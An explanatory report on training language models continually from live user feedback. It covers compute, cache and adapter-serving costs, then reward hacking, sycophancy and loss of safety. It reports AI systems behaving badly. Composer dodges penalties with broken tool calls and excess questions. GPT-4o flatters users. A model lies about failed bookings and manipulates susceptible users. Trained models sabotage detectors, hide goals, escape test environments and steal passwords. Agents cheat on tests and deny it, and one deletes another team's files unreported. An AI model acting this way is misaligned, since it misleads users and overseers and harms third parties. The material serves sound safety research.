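A rough calculation gives the same figure. In a long text, most of the work is comparing tokens with one another, so reading T tokens takes about aT² operations, where a depends on the model. A gradient step goes through the text once to compute the loss and once in reverse to compute the slopes. If both passes cost the same, the step takes 2aT². Generating another xT tokens takes a(x + x²/2)T², because each new token looks back at the text and at the tokens generated before it. The two costs are equal when

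x + x²/2 = 2

which gives x ≈ 1.24. In practice the reverse pass usually takes about twice as much work as the forward one, which would raise the estimate to about 1.65T. The step still finishes sooner than the generation would, because a chip can process an existing text in parallel but has to generate new tokens one at a time.

Query-only training, which reuses the stored keys and values, needs much less computation. For a model with 8 billion weights on one A100 chip, Bansal and colleagues report 354 seconds to read 128,000 tokens and another 20 seconds for 32 query-only steps. The extra time seems to have been calculated rather than measured separately for each text length, because it is identical to a hundredth of a second for texts of 8,000, 32,000 and 128,000 tokens.

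Some methods also slow down training before release. TTT-E2E's initial training is slow on short texts, partly because the standard fast code for attention can't compute the gradients of gradients that the outer loop needs. At 128,000 tokens, though, Tandon and colleagues found it 1.2 times as fast as ordinary training. They suggested starting from an ordinary pretrained model and using the slow method only at the end, but had not tried this. If 5% of the training steps took 3.4 times as long, training would take 12% longer, compared with 240% longer if every step did. This extra time is needed once per model, whereas the computation for gradient steps recurs with every update.

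### Why an update makes saved work out of date

A system often keeps the KV cache of a text that it will need again, such as a staff handbook placed at the start of every session. The stored keys and values are correct only for the weights that produced them. Suppose a weight of 2.0 turns an input of 3 into a key of 6.0. If an update raises the weight to 2.1, the key should be 6.3. The layer's output also changes, so the cached keys in later layers are wrong even if those layers' weights stayed the same. The system can either process the handbook again or use the old cache and accept some error.

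Cao, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *CacheReforge*, measured this error for adapters that keep changing. Across 72 combinations of conditions, the old cache was good enough in 37, recomputing some of the affected layers was enough in 18, and the other 17 required recomputing all of them. Their system records which version of the adapter produced each layer's cache. It then estimates the risk of keeping that cache:

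risk = sensitivity of the layer × distance the adapter has moved since

If a layer's sensitivity is 0.5, its risk reaches the threshold of 1 once the adapter has moved by 2. The system recomputes everything from the first affected layer to the last one over the threshold. On average it recomputed 5.44% of the layers and spent 93.2% less time on the cache than a fresh reading would take. It also removed 92.4% of the KL divergence that the old cache caused. The sensitivities have to be measured in advance for each model, adapter design and type of work. The tests used models with at most 7 billion weights.

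Separate adapters prevent cache reuse even when none of them changes, because two users' adapters compute different keys for the same handbook. vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, therefore keeps their caches apart by default, according to *Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA* (2025). *Macaron-V1* (2026), which describes a continual-learning system with several specialist adapters, also reports that switching specialists invalidates the part of the cache that depends on the adapter.

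*Shared-Prefix KV Reuse Across Standard LoRA Adapters* (Rajput, 2026) tried sharing the cache anyway. The main model read an 8,000-token text once, and adapters then answered from its cache. The wait for the first token fell from 486 to 30 milliseconds, but the initial reading took 417 milliseconds, so nearly all the saving comes from the second adapter onwards. Accuracy on school mathematics fell by 4.6 points, from 54.4% to 49.8%, with one adapter and by only 0.8 points with another trained from a different random start. *Activated LoRA* (2025) avoids this loss with an adapter that switches on only after the shared text, so the main model's cache is exactly right. However, developers have to train adapters specially to work this way, and the adapters can't change how the model reads the shared text.

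### Storing a million adapters

An adapter with 40 million weights takes 80 MB at two bytes per weight, so storing one for each of a million users takes 80 TB. Kliukovkin (2026), in *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?*, examined 7,051 public LoRA adapters and found a median file size of about 160 MB for models with 8 billion weights. Those files usually use four bytes per weight, so 80 MB is a realistic size at two. A full copy of such a model takes 16 GB, 200 times as much as the adapter.

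A few large hard drives can hold 80 TB, so disk space is a minor obstacle. GPU memory is far scarcer. The same adapters would fill 1,000 GPUs that have 80 GB of memory each, not counting the main model.

An adapter that is still learning also needs more storage than a finished one. *MinT* (Mind Lab, 2026) describes a system that trains many adapters in turn on one main model. Whenever it switches adapters, it has to save the optimiser's running averages and any unused training records as well as the weights. Adam, a common optimiser, keeps two averages per weight, which at four bytes each add 320 MB per user, or 320 TB for a million users. Keeping earlier versions of every adapter for rollback adds another 80 TB per version.

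### Serving many adapters together

When a model generates text, a GPU typically spends more time fetching weights from memory than calculating with them. If 30 users share a model, the GPU can batch their requests, fetching each weight once and using it for all 30. If each user had a separate model, the GPU would have to fetch 30 sets of weights.

LoRA keeps most of this benefit. For an input x, a layer computes

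xW + xAB

where W is the shared table of weights and A and B are one user's two thin tables. The GPU can compute xW for everyone in one large multiplication, but, as *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) explains, the users' different adapters can't go into that same multiplication. The extra arithmetic is small. For a 4,096 by 4,096 table and an adapter of rank 8, xAB takes 0.4% as many multiplications as xW. The difficulty is that the adapters have different sizes and sit in different parts of memory.

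In *S-LoRA*, Sheng, Cao and colleagues (2023) wrote GPU programs for these irregular calculations. Their system keeps all adapters in the computer's main memory and copies only those in use to the GPU. It also checks the queue of waiting requests to fetch the next adapters early. Adapters and KV caches share one pool of GPU memory, divided into small, equal-sized pages, so when the system removes an adapter, its space can hold another user's cache.

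With a 7-billion-weight model on one 80 GB GPU, S-LoRA handled 8.05 requests a second with five adapters and 7.61 with 2,000. A system that ran a full merged copy of the model for each adapter handled 2.04 requests a second with five adapters and ran out of memory with 100. S-LoRA barely slowed down because the number of adapters in use at any moment stayed about the same. But these adapters had a rank of 8, half the median of 16 that Kliukovkin found in public adapters.

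S-LoRA's code has not changed since January 2024, but its approach is now standard. vLLM and SGLang, another widely used program, both batch requests for different adapters and can load or remove adapters while running. Kliukovkin reviewed 62 systems for serving many adapters, half of them from 2026. Their main experiments used a median of 20 adapters, and only ten reported any test with 1,000 or more. Mind Lab built a catalogue of a million adapters, but its serving tests had only 64 loaded and ready.

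Personal adapters may also be harder to serve than the ones in use today. Kliukovkin cites a service in which five of more than a thousand adapters received over 70% of the requests, so keeping those five on the GPU is enough to handle most requests. A personal adapter serves only one person, who may return hours after the system has removed it. Fetching an 80 MB adapter at 1 GB a second takes 0.08 seconds, which a chat user would hardly notice. But Mind Lab found that loading new adapters could slow down other users' requests. Its system therefore loads each new version in the background and makes it available only when ready, so the user waits longer to benefit from the latest training.

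Mind Lab also found ways to speed up frequent updates. Sending only the adapter from training to serving, instead of a merged copy of the whole model, made that step 18.3 times as fast for a model with 4 billion weights and 2.85 times as fast for one with 30 billion. For models whose adapters consist of many small pieces, packing the pieces together made loading about 8.5 times as fast.

### Feedback that happens only once

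A system can't rerun a live conversation as it can a simulated task, so Fallah and colleagues reuse each stored exchange. With one reinforcement learning method, results improved as they kept examples in use for longer, up to 25 updates. At 50, training became unstable because the examples came from an increasingly outdated model. Self-distillation still worked at 50. More computing can therefore extract more from each user reaction, up to a point. Their system also needed a separate training GPU for a single small model, and providing one for each user would be far too expensive.

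A system needs more feedback to detect a smaller improvement. Telling a 25% acceptance rate from a 50% one takes about 27 suggestions from each version, compared with the 15,000 needed to tell 25% from 26%. One person's reactions can quickly reveal a strong preference, such as for short summaries, but are far too few to detect small gains in quality.

### Shared, organisational and personal learning

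Suppose a provider has a million users in 1,000 organisations of equal size. Each user reacts to ten answers a day, each adapter trains for one minute a night on one GPU, and each user's notes take up 10,000 tokens, or about 40 KB. The last column shows how long it would take to collect the 30,000 reactions needed to detect a one-point improvement like the one above.

| Design | Nightly training | Storage | Time to collect 30,000 reactions |
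|---|---|---|---|
| One shared model | One run for everyone | 16 GB per saved version | 4 minutes |
| One adapter per organisation | 17 GPU-hours | 80 GB | 3 days |
| One adapter per user | 16,700 GPU-hours | 80 TB | 8 years |
| Text memory for each user | None | 40 GB | 8 years, but one clear explanation can be enough |

The shared model is the easiest to serve, because every request uses the same weights, and it gets by far the most feedback. But each update makes everyone's saved caches out of date at once, and a lesson such as one firm's £10,000 signing limit would be wrong for most other users. An adapter for each organisation can hold such a lesson. All 1,000 adapters would fit in the main memory of a large server, and S-LoRA has handled 2,000.

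In this example, training personal adapters would occupy about 700 GPUs all day. Each adapter would also need its own safety tests and, after a bad update, perhaps its own retraining.

Text memory takes little storage and leaves the weights unchanged, so requests can still be batched together, and the cache of a shared handbook stays valid if the notes come after it. Most of its overhead comes from use, because the model has to reread the notes in each session or keep their cache. In Rajput's tests, the cache for 8,192 tokens took up 940 MB for a model with only 1.7 billion weights, more than ten times as much as the 80 MB adapter. Retrieving only the relevant notes reduces this overhead.

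If computing became ten times cheaper, the nightly cost of personal adapters would fall to that of about 70 GPUs today, and reading notes would become cheaper too. Collecting 30,000 reactions from one person would still take eight years, and some bugs would still take a week to appear. A provider could use the cheaper computing to run judge models or simulated users, but these introduce their own errors. For a single user, changing weights may also bring little benefit for the extra expense. In the OpenClaw-RL experiment, saved memories worked about as quickly.

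## What happens when a model is optimised hard against live feedback?

Feedback from real users is slow to collect and measures what they want imperfectly. Cursor wants useful code but rewards edits that stay in the file. A chatbot company wants to give good advice but can only count thumbs-up ratings. A little training on such a score usually improves both the score and the product. With more training, the score can rise without the product improving, because the model finds ways to score well that its designers did not want. This is known as reward hacking.

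### Why a higher score can mean a worse model

Reinforcement learning usually maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work from the standard solution to this problem:

π_β(y|x) = π_base(y|x) · e^(βr(x,y)) / Z

Here π_base is the original model's probability of giving answer y to request x, r is the reward, and Z makes the new probabilities add up to 1. A larger β means the training optimises harder, with a weaker penalty for changing the model.

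Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. A bland reply earns a reward of 0 and is worth 0 to the user. Useful criticism earns 1 and is worth 1. Lavish praise earns 2 but is worth −5, because the user then invests in the plan.

| β | Bland reply | Useful criticism | Lavish praise | Average reward | Average value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59% | 40% | 1% | 0.42 | 0.35 |
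| 1 | 34% | 62% | 4% | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 14% | 72% | 13% | 0.99 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 5% | 63% | 32% | 1.27 | −0.96 |

The reward rises at every step, while the value to the user improves slightly and then collapses, so a developer who watched only the reward would see steady progress. Lavish praise is too rare to matter at first, but each increase of 1 in β multiplies its likelihood relative to useful criticism by about 2.7.

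### Cursor's two reward hacks

Cursor's live training originally discarded any example in which Composer made an invalid tool call. Jackson and colleagues report that Composer learned to make an invalid call on tasks it was likely to fail, and so avoided the negative reward.

Cursor has not published its rewards, but simple numbers show the incentive. Suppose success earns +1, failure earns −1, and Composer has a 30% chance of succeeding at a task. Trying then earns, on average,

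0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.4

A discarded example leaves the weights unchanged, as a reward of 0 does in the policy-gradient formula. A broken call therefore has an effective reward of 0, which is higher than the expected reward of −0.4 for trying. If the chance of success is p, the expected reward for trying is 2p − 1, so a broken call has the higher reward on every task that Composer fails more than half the time.

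Cursor fixed this by including broken calls as negative examples. If a broken call also earns −1, a real attempt has a higher expected reward whenever Composer has any chance of success.

The other hack was harder to fix. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, so it could not be penalised for code it didn't write. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. With the same numbers, a question earns 0 and a risky edit earns −0.4. The reward function also never began to penalise further questions, however many Composer asked, so the share of responses with edits would have kept falling steeply.

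Cursor couldn't simply count questions as failures, because a good assistant asks when a request is ambiguous. If each question scored −1, Composer would guess rather than ask, even with only a small chance of being right. At −0.2, it would ask only when its chance of success was below 40%, but the right threshold depends on how much damage a wrong edit would do. Jackson and colleagues say they noticed the fall in editing through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the editing rate, but they don't give the new formula.

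### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it markedly more sycophantic, meaning too eager to agree with users and please them. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, put ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million.

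The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Giving user ratings more weight can make a flattering answer score higher than an honest one, even if the ratings themselves stay the same. In an invented example, an honest answer scores 1.0 on the main signal and 0.4 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 1.0. If the main signal counts for 70% of the total and user ratings for the rest, the honest answer scores higher, by 0.82 to 0.65. If the main signal counts for only 40%, the flattering one does, by 0.80 to 0.64.

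OpenAI's pre-release tests mostly looked good, but none of the tests used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. In a small A/B test, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive user data. The A/B test was a poor check for sycophancy because it relied partly on the same kind of rating that had probably helped to cause it.

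The release finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see a problem, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It later added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking releases over behavioural problems even when A/B results looked good.

The GPT-4o update used ratings from users, but it was an ordinary periodic update rather than continuous learning, with several days of testing and observation around its release. A loop that releases a new version every five hours gives testers much less time to report that something feels off.

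### How often ratings favour agreement

Shapira and colleagues measured the bias towards agreeing with users in publicly available reward models. They used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first answer. For each question, they compared the rewards for 64 responses that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing responses received a higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the questions.

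They then optimised harder by having a model write more answers to each question and keeping the one with the highest reward. The model agreed with more mistakes on questions where the reward favoured agreement, and with fewer on the others. Harder optimisation therefore isn't always harmful. Its effect depends on which answers the reward favours. The model's own confidence also matters, because moderate training has little to amplify if the model almost never agreed with a particular mistake to begin with.

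Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who asked the question rates the answer, because someone who holds a false belief will tend to prefer answers that agree with it. They did not test this. Live feedback nearly always comes from the person who asked.

One proposed remedy reduces the reward when the model agrees with a false belief, by just enough to stop training from increasing such agreement. This requires a detector that reliably recognises agreement, and hard optimisation may teach the model to exploit the detector's mistakes.

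### Learning which users to manipulate

A model can also learn to behave badly only with the users who reward it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. They repeatedly collected conversations with the latest version and trained it on the ratings.

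Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. As a therapy chatbot, the model encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or steal, because those users rated encouragement highly. As a booking assistant, it learned to tell users that their booking had succeeded when the booking tool had returned an error. The users could not see the tool and gave good ratings.

The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users susceptible to this kind of manipulation. The model learned to identify them from hints about their character and behaved properly with nearly everyone else. If a satisfied user gives +1 and a dissatisfied one gives −1, good advice for everyone earns an average of 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96, while harmful encouragement for everyone earns −0.96. Giving harmful encouragement only to the susceptible 2% and good advice to the rest earns 1, so training pushes the model towards targeting them.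 The gain over giving everyone good advice is only 0.04, which would be easy to overlook in an average.

This targeted model scored no differently from the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Adding safety examples to models' training data, up to 75% of the total, did little to reduce the harm but improved their scores on those tests. Using a separate model to remove harmful conversations before training reduced harm in some settings. However, the booking assistant stopped lying but learned to talk users out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination.

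The 2024 experiments used models with at most 27 billion parameters, and other language models played the users. The researchers also chose settings where they expected manipulation to be rewarded. The results show that training can produce targeted manipulation when some users reward it, but the experiments did not measure how often real users reward it.

Later evidence from real use suggests that the incentive exists, though severe cases are rare. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that it might distort users' beliefs, replace their value judgements or take over personal decisions. The most common severe problem, a risk of distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk got a larger share of thumbs-up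 ratings than usual. This is a correlation, and the researchers did not train a model on the ratings to see what it would learn.

### Raising the score by changing the users

A system can also improve its score by changing who uses it or what they want. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, use the term auto-induced distributional shift for any change a learning system causes in its own future inputs. Such a change can be good, as when a collision warning makes drivers brake and collisions become rarer in the system's own data.

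Suppose a coding assistant has 100 equally active users. Half of them accept 80% of its edits, and the other half, who are more demanding, accept 40%. The overall acceptance rate is 60%. If 40 of the demanding users give up on the assistant, the rate rises to 73%, although the assistant hasn't improved for anyone. Flattery can distort feedback in the same way. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found that some people who noticed flattery stopped conversing with the chatbot and used it only for practical tasks, so later conversations would contain fewer of their objections.

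The users who stay may change as well. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulated perfectly rational users who knew that a chatbot might be flattering them but did not know how much. Some still became convinced of false beliefs. They could detect and discount very strong flattery more easily, so a moderately sycophantic chatbot may mislead such users more. Real people may be easier or harder to mislead than these simulated users.

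Krueger and colleagues distinguish between an incentive that exists and one that training can act on. Suppose a model could raise next month's scores by driving away a critic. If training scores each answer only by the reaction it gets within the hour, the model gets no credit for that later gain. The critic may still leave, but training does not push the model to cause it.

A second layer of selection can change this. In one of their tests, a program predicts two random numbers that average zero, so the best prediction for each in any single round is 0. But if it predicts slightly more than 0.5 for one number, the other stops varying in the next round. If each number has a variance of 1, predicting 0 for both gives an average squared error of 2 per round, and this trick lowers it to about 1.25. Programs trained with ordinary gradient methods did not learn the trick, because each training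 step lowers only the current error. But when the researchers trained several programs in parallel and regularly replaced the worst with copies of the best, the trick often spread.

A company that compares several versions of a model for a month and keeps the one with the best user figures is doing something similar to training on live feedback. Rewarding long-term satisfaction would penalise advice that users later regret, but it would also reward the model for making users easier to please. Williams and colleagues tried training over conversations of up to ten steps, but the training was too unstable to increase the harm.

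Krueger and colleagues proposed moving each learner between separate copies of its environment, so that it would not later benefit from changes it had made. This worked in the simple tests but not in their simulation of a news recommender.

### When learning to cheat changes other behaviour

In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* that a reward hack can spread much further than a local fault like Composer's broken calls. They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding environments from Anthropic's real training that they knew were vulnerable to such cheating. One cheat made the test program exit early and report success.

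Once the model had learned to cheat, it also behaved worse on tests unrelated to passing programming tasks, in ways the training had never rewarded. It cooperated with malicious users, and in its private reasoning it planned to hide its real goals. When the researchers asked it to help write a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the tool in 12% of attempts.

Ordinary safety training made the model behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent. Three remedies worked better: preventing the cheating, using more varied safety training, and inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this setting. With this prompting, the model still cheated almost every time, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. The researchers attribute this to the model no longer associating cheating with being harmful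 in general. Inoculation prompting would be awkward in live training, because telling the model that it may cheat could lead it to cheat on a customer's real work.

Anthropic returned to the question in August 2026 with a much more capable model, trained on 80 environments with known loopholes. In simulated security tests, the model broke out of its test environment, stole passwords and attacked outside systems to get an answer key. It behaved well when there was no obvious score to gain. OpenAI uses the term reward-seeking for the underlying tendency of a model to infer what its grader rewards and adjust its behaviour to match. Such a model could pass a safety test because it recognises what the test rewards.

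These experiments used artificial tasks, so a model trained on live feedback may not generalise in the same way. But if live feedback rewards cheating, even briefly, the effects could remain after the company corrects the reward.

### How often current models cheat

The security company Gray Swan launched the newest comparison, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, in December 2026. Its reward-hacking test gives agents ordinary tasks with an opportunity to cheat. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. The table combines Gray Swan's figure for Gemini 4 Neon with the figures in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

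| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The differences are far too large to be noise, and the low scores are good evidence that developers can train agents to cheat less. The scenarios are built to tempt the agent, so the figures don't measure how often agents cheat in everyday use.

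How often agents cheat depends heavily on the situation. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. When told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round. Agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat copied it 94% of the time, and most copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected". On a new problem with no shared record, 70% of agents cheated if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% of those that had not. The cheating spread through text alone, so recording a cheat in shared memory as a warning could teach other agents to use it.

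Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable check. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute found that all five frontier models it tested cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that most would not admit it when asked. Developers' own checks can fail too. After a series of security incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not led it to expect misbehaviour as severe as this. It thinks better training environments have since reduced the problem, but expects reward hacking to become harder to prevent as models improve.

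### Do real users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more to exploit, because every step from collecting data to calculating the reward can contain a loophole. They argue that it also makes cheating easier to detect. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users who are trying to get something done will object, which alerts developers to a flaw they can fix. Simulations have another weakness. Cassano told Sequoia Capital that Composer sometimes detected that it was in an artificial environment and tried tricks it had learned there.

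The argument works well for failures that users can see. Someone who asks for a bug fix and gets a broken tool call knows at once that the bug is still there. But a complaint corrects the model only if it affects the reward or reaches an engineer. The broken calls earned no penalty however annoyed users were, and Cursor says it caught the excessive questions by monitoring and doesn't mention complaints. Jackson and colleagues also write that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it must improve the model. That is correct, but reward hacking occurs because the reward doesn't fully capture what users want.

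Flattery is a harder case because people tend to like it. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) tested 1,604 people and found that they rated flattering answers as better, trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), people solved problems with a very sycophantic chatbot and a less sycophantic one. Only 7 of 24 could describe the difference in those terms. Some thought the worse chatbot's answers were their own fault for asking poor questions. Users who blame themselves would not report a fault in the model.

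The person rating a model may have no way of knowing about a hidden defect. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted 9,100 MB of files that another team was still using and did not report it. The user would see the free space and might well be pleased, but the team that lost its files would have no chance to rate the agent.

Public complaints are also mostly about conspicuous failures. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified reports of misbehaving agents, each of which can fall into several categories. Of these, 43% involve doing more than the user asked and 17% involve destructive actions, but only 1.2% involve tampering with tests and 0.4% hidden backdoors. The last two may be rare, or users may seldom discover them.

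User ratings can miss delayed harm. Sharma and colleagues found that ratings fell below average when users showed signs of regretting something they had done on Claude's advice. A system that waited long enough for feedback could learn from that regret. But users who had adopted false beliefs and seemed to act on them still rated their conversations favourably, so waiting longer would not have exposed the problem.

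## Can ordinary use erode a model's safe behaviour or change its goals?

Reward hacking starts with a faulty reward, but agents can also become less safe by learning from harmless work, with no hostile user and no reward for misbehaving. Researchers have measured this since 2025 by testing whether agents still refuse dangerous requests. Most of the argument about whether continual learning could also change a model's goals is conjecture.

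### Harmless memories, harmful results

In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents memories of harmless tasks and then sent them harmful requests. They tested seven models and kept their weights fixed. Some agents built their memories from 812 tasks on mock shopping, forum and software sites, and others from 269 chores in a simulated home. At each step, the system put the three most relevant memories into the agent's context. The table shows the attack success rate (the share of harmful requests that an agent carries out) for four of the models.

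| Model | Browser requests, no memories | Browser requests, with memories | Household requests, no memories | Household requests, with memories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.0% | 50.0% | 21.2% | 29.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.0% | 23.0% | 30.1% | 39.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0% | 61.0% | 24.5% | 36.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.0% | 53.0% | 25.3% | 28.6% |

The rate rose for all seven models on both tests, and by 1.8 to 6.7 points on a third test. Some of the increases are small. On the browser test, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out only six more of the 100 requests. But increases in all 21 results are very unlikely to be due to chance.

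One of the harmful household requests is to pour water on an alarm clock and switch it on. For this request, the system retrieved memories containing advice to focus on the objects needed for the task and to find the target object before acting. The advice is sensible, but it covers only how to finish a task, not when to refuse one. The researchers examined cases in which memories had turned a safe response into an unsafe one and found that advice about carrying out actions was the main cause.

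In the household test, though, 18–39% of these cases, depending on the model, came from better performance rather than weaker caution. The memories helped the agent format its plan correctly, so it could complete a harmful task that it had previously failed at.

A longer context can also make a model behave worse, whatever the context contains. To check for this, Zhao and colleagues replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length. GPT-4o then carried out 38% of the browser requests, compared with 37% originally and 51% with memories it had collected as it worked. This control is imperfect because the extra instructions also spelled out the agent's constraints, which may have made it more careful.

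When agents kept adding memories during use, their attack success rates rose early and never returned to the starting level. In the longest run, Qwen3-32B went through more than 800 steps of harmless work, and its attack success rate rose from about 52% to just over 55%, a modest increase of about 20 of the 657 test cases. Retrieving more memories at once also made agents less safe, even though each memory was harmless.

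Real users also make some harmful requests, so the researchers added memories of 50 such requests. Memories of carrying them out made GPT-4o steadily less safe. Memories of refusing them limited this decline, but the agent then completed fewer harmless tasks.

### Misevolution in weights, memory, tools and workflow

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) use "misevolution" to mean harmful side effects of an agent's attempts to improve itself. They looked for it in the agent's weights, memory, tools and workflow (the series of steps that the surrounding software makes the model follow).

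Their largest memory effect was in a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, which worked on software repairs for three rounds and saved general strategies. With these strategies in its context, it refused 54.4% of requests for malicious code, down from 99.4%. Its attack success rate rose less, from 0.6% to 20.6%, because it often didn't comply successfully even when it didn't refuse.

The workflow experiment used Qwen2.5-72B and an automatic search for the best series of steps for programming tasks. In the winning workflow, which looked harmless, the model wrote three answers and a further step chose one. That step favoured detailed answers, and the most detailed answer to a malicious request can be the most dangerous.

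Simple safety instructions recovered only part of the loss:

| What changed | Refusals before | Refusals after | Refusals with an added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% (treat memories as reference, not rules) |
| Workflow | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% (consider safety when choosing an answer) |

Memory can also cause a sudden failure. A simulated customer service agent behaved safely for about 50 rounds. It then granted an unreasonable refund request, received a high rating and concluded that refunds lead to high ratings. By round 60, its safety had collapsed.

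In the tool experiment, agents wrote a tool for one task and could then reuse it in a riskier one, such as unpacking an archive that might contain a malicious file path. Agents handled 65.5% of the second tasks unsafely, averaged over eight models. This figure is harder to interpret, because an agent that wrote new insecure code for every task could fail in the same way.

### SEABench: comparing an agent with a copy that does not learn

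Researchers can check whether learning caused a failure by giving the same test to an otherwise identical agent that has not learned. Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) did this in *SEABENCH* with a personal assistant that had access to a fictional user's email, calendar, finances and health records. The assistant first did ordinary tasks, received feedback and could change one part of itself, either its standing instructions, its memory or its tools. The researchers then prevented further changes and tested its safety.

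If a user complains that the assistant left out details when preparing for a medical appointment, the assistant might write itself a rule to include every relevant record. The rule helps with the next appointment, but the assistant might also follow it when the user's employer asks about a day off, and send the employer medical details.

Das and colleagues tested Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.6 Luna. The agents that had learned completed 47.2% of the final test tasks, compared with 35.7% for those that had not. But they failed 316 of 720 safety tests, while the agents that had not learned failed none.

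The contrast between 316 and 0 greatly exaggerates the usual effect. The researchers kept only starting tests that the non-learning agent passed, then repeatedly rewrote them to find cases where only the learning agent failed. Across all the versions they tried, the learning agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 times (32%) and the non-learning agents failed 833 times (24%). The difference of eight percentage points is a fairer estimate, though it still comes from a search for failures.

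Changes to tools led to the most failures in the final tests (56%), followed by changes to instructions (39%) and memory (37%). For example, one agent wrote a tool that removed private details only if the agent requested this, when it should have removed them by default.

Das and colleagues also tried to trace each failure to a particular change. They used a judge model to score how likely it was that a note or tool the agent had written for itself caused the failure. Removing that change and running the test again would give stronger evidence, but they leave this to future work. Their comparison supports the conclusion that learning as a whole made the agents less safe, but it can't establish which note or tool was responsible.

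### When training changes the weights

A model can forget how to refuse dangerous requests, as it can forget any other ability. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained four small models on mathematics or programming and measured 15 aspects of their behaviour, including refusals, truthfulness and willingness to accept correction. Supervised fine-tuning changed the scores by 4.96 points on average and reinforcement learning by 1.53. This fits the earlier finding that reinforcement learning usually causes less forgetting.

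Supervised fine-tuning changed the models' behaviour by as much as 26 points in directions that nobody had chosen, though about half of the changes were improvements. A strong KL penalty roughly halved the average change, but it reduced good changes as well as bad ones.

Reinforcement learning sometimes does more harm than this. Shao and colleagues tested models that had written their own coding problems and trained on them with reinforcement learning. All of the models had become less safe, although the problems contained nothing harmful. Safety training afterwards raised one model's share of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%.

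Some harmless examples are riskier than others. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, trained three models to answer harmless requests that they had tended to refuse. The models then also complied with harmful requests more often, provided that the training answers differed enough from the models' original responses and no superficial cue distinguished the harmless requests from the harmful ones. Users often complain when a model refuses something harmless, and training on those complaints could weaken refusals that the developer wants to keep.

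### Protecting safety as if it were an old task

If loss of safety is a kind of forgetting, methods that protect old skills should help. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, tested several, and the most reliable was dark experience replay (DER). Before the new training starts, the developer stores some dangerous requests together with the safe model's raw scores for possible next tokens, which the model turns into probabilities. Training then minimises

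L(θ) = L_user(θ) + λ · average of ‖f_θ(x) − z‖²

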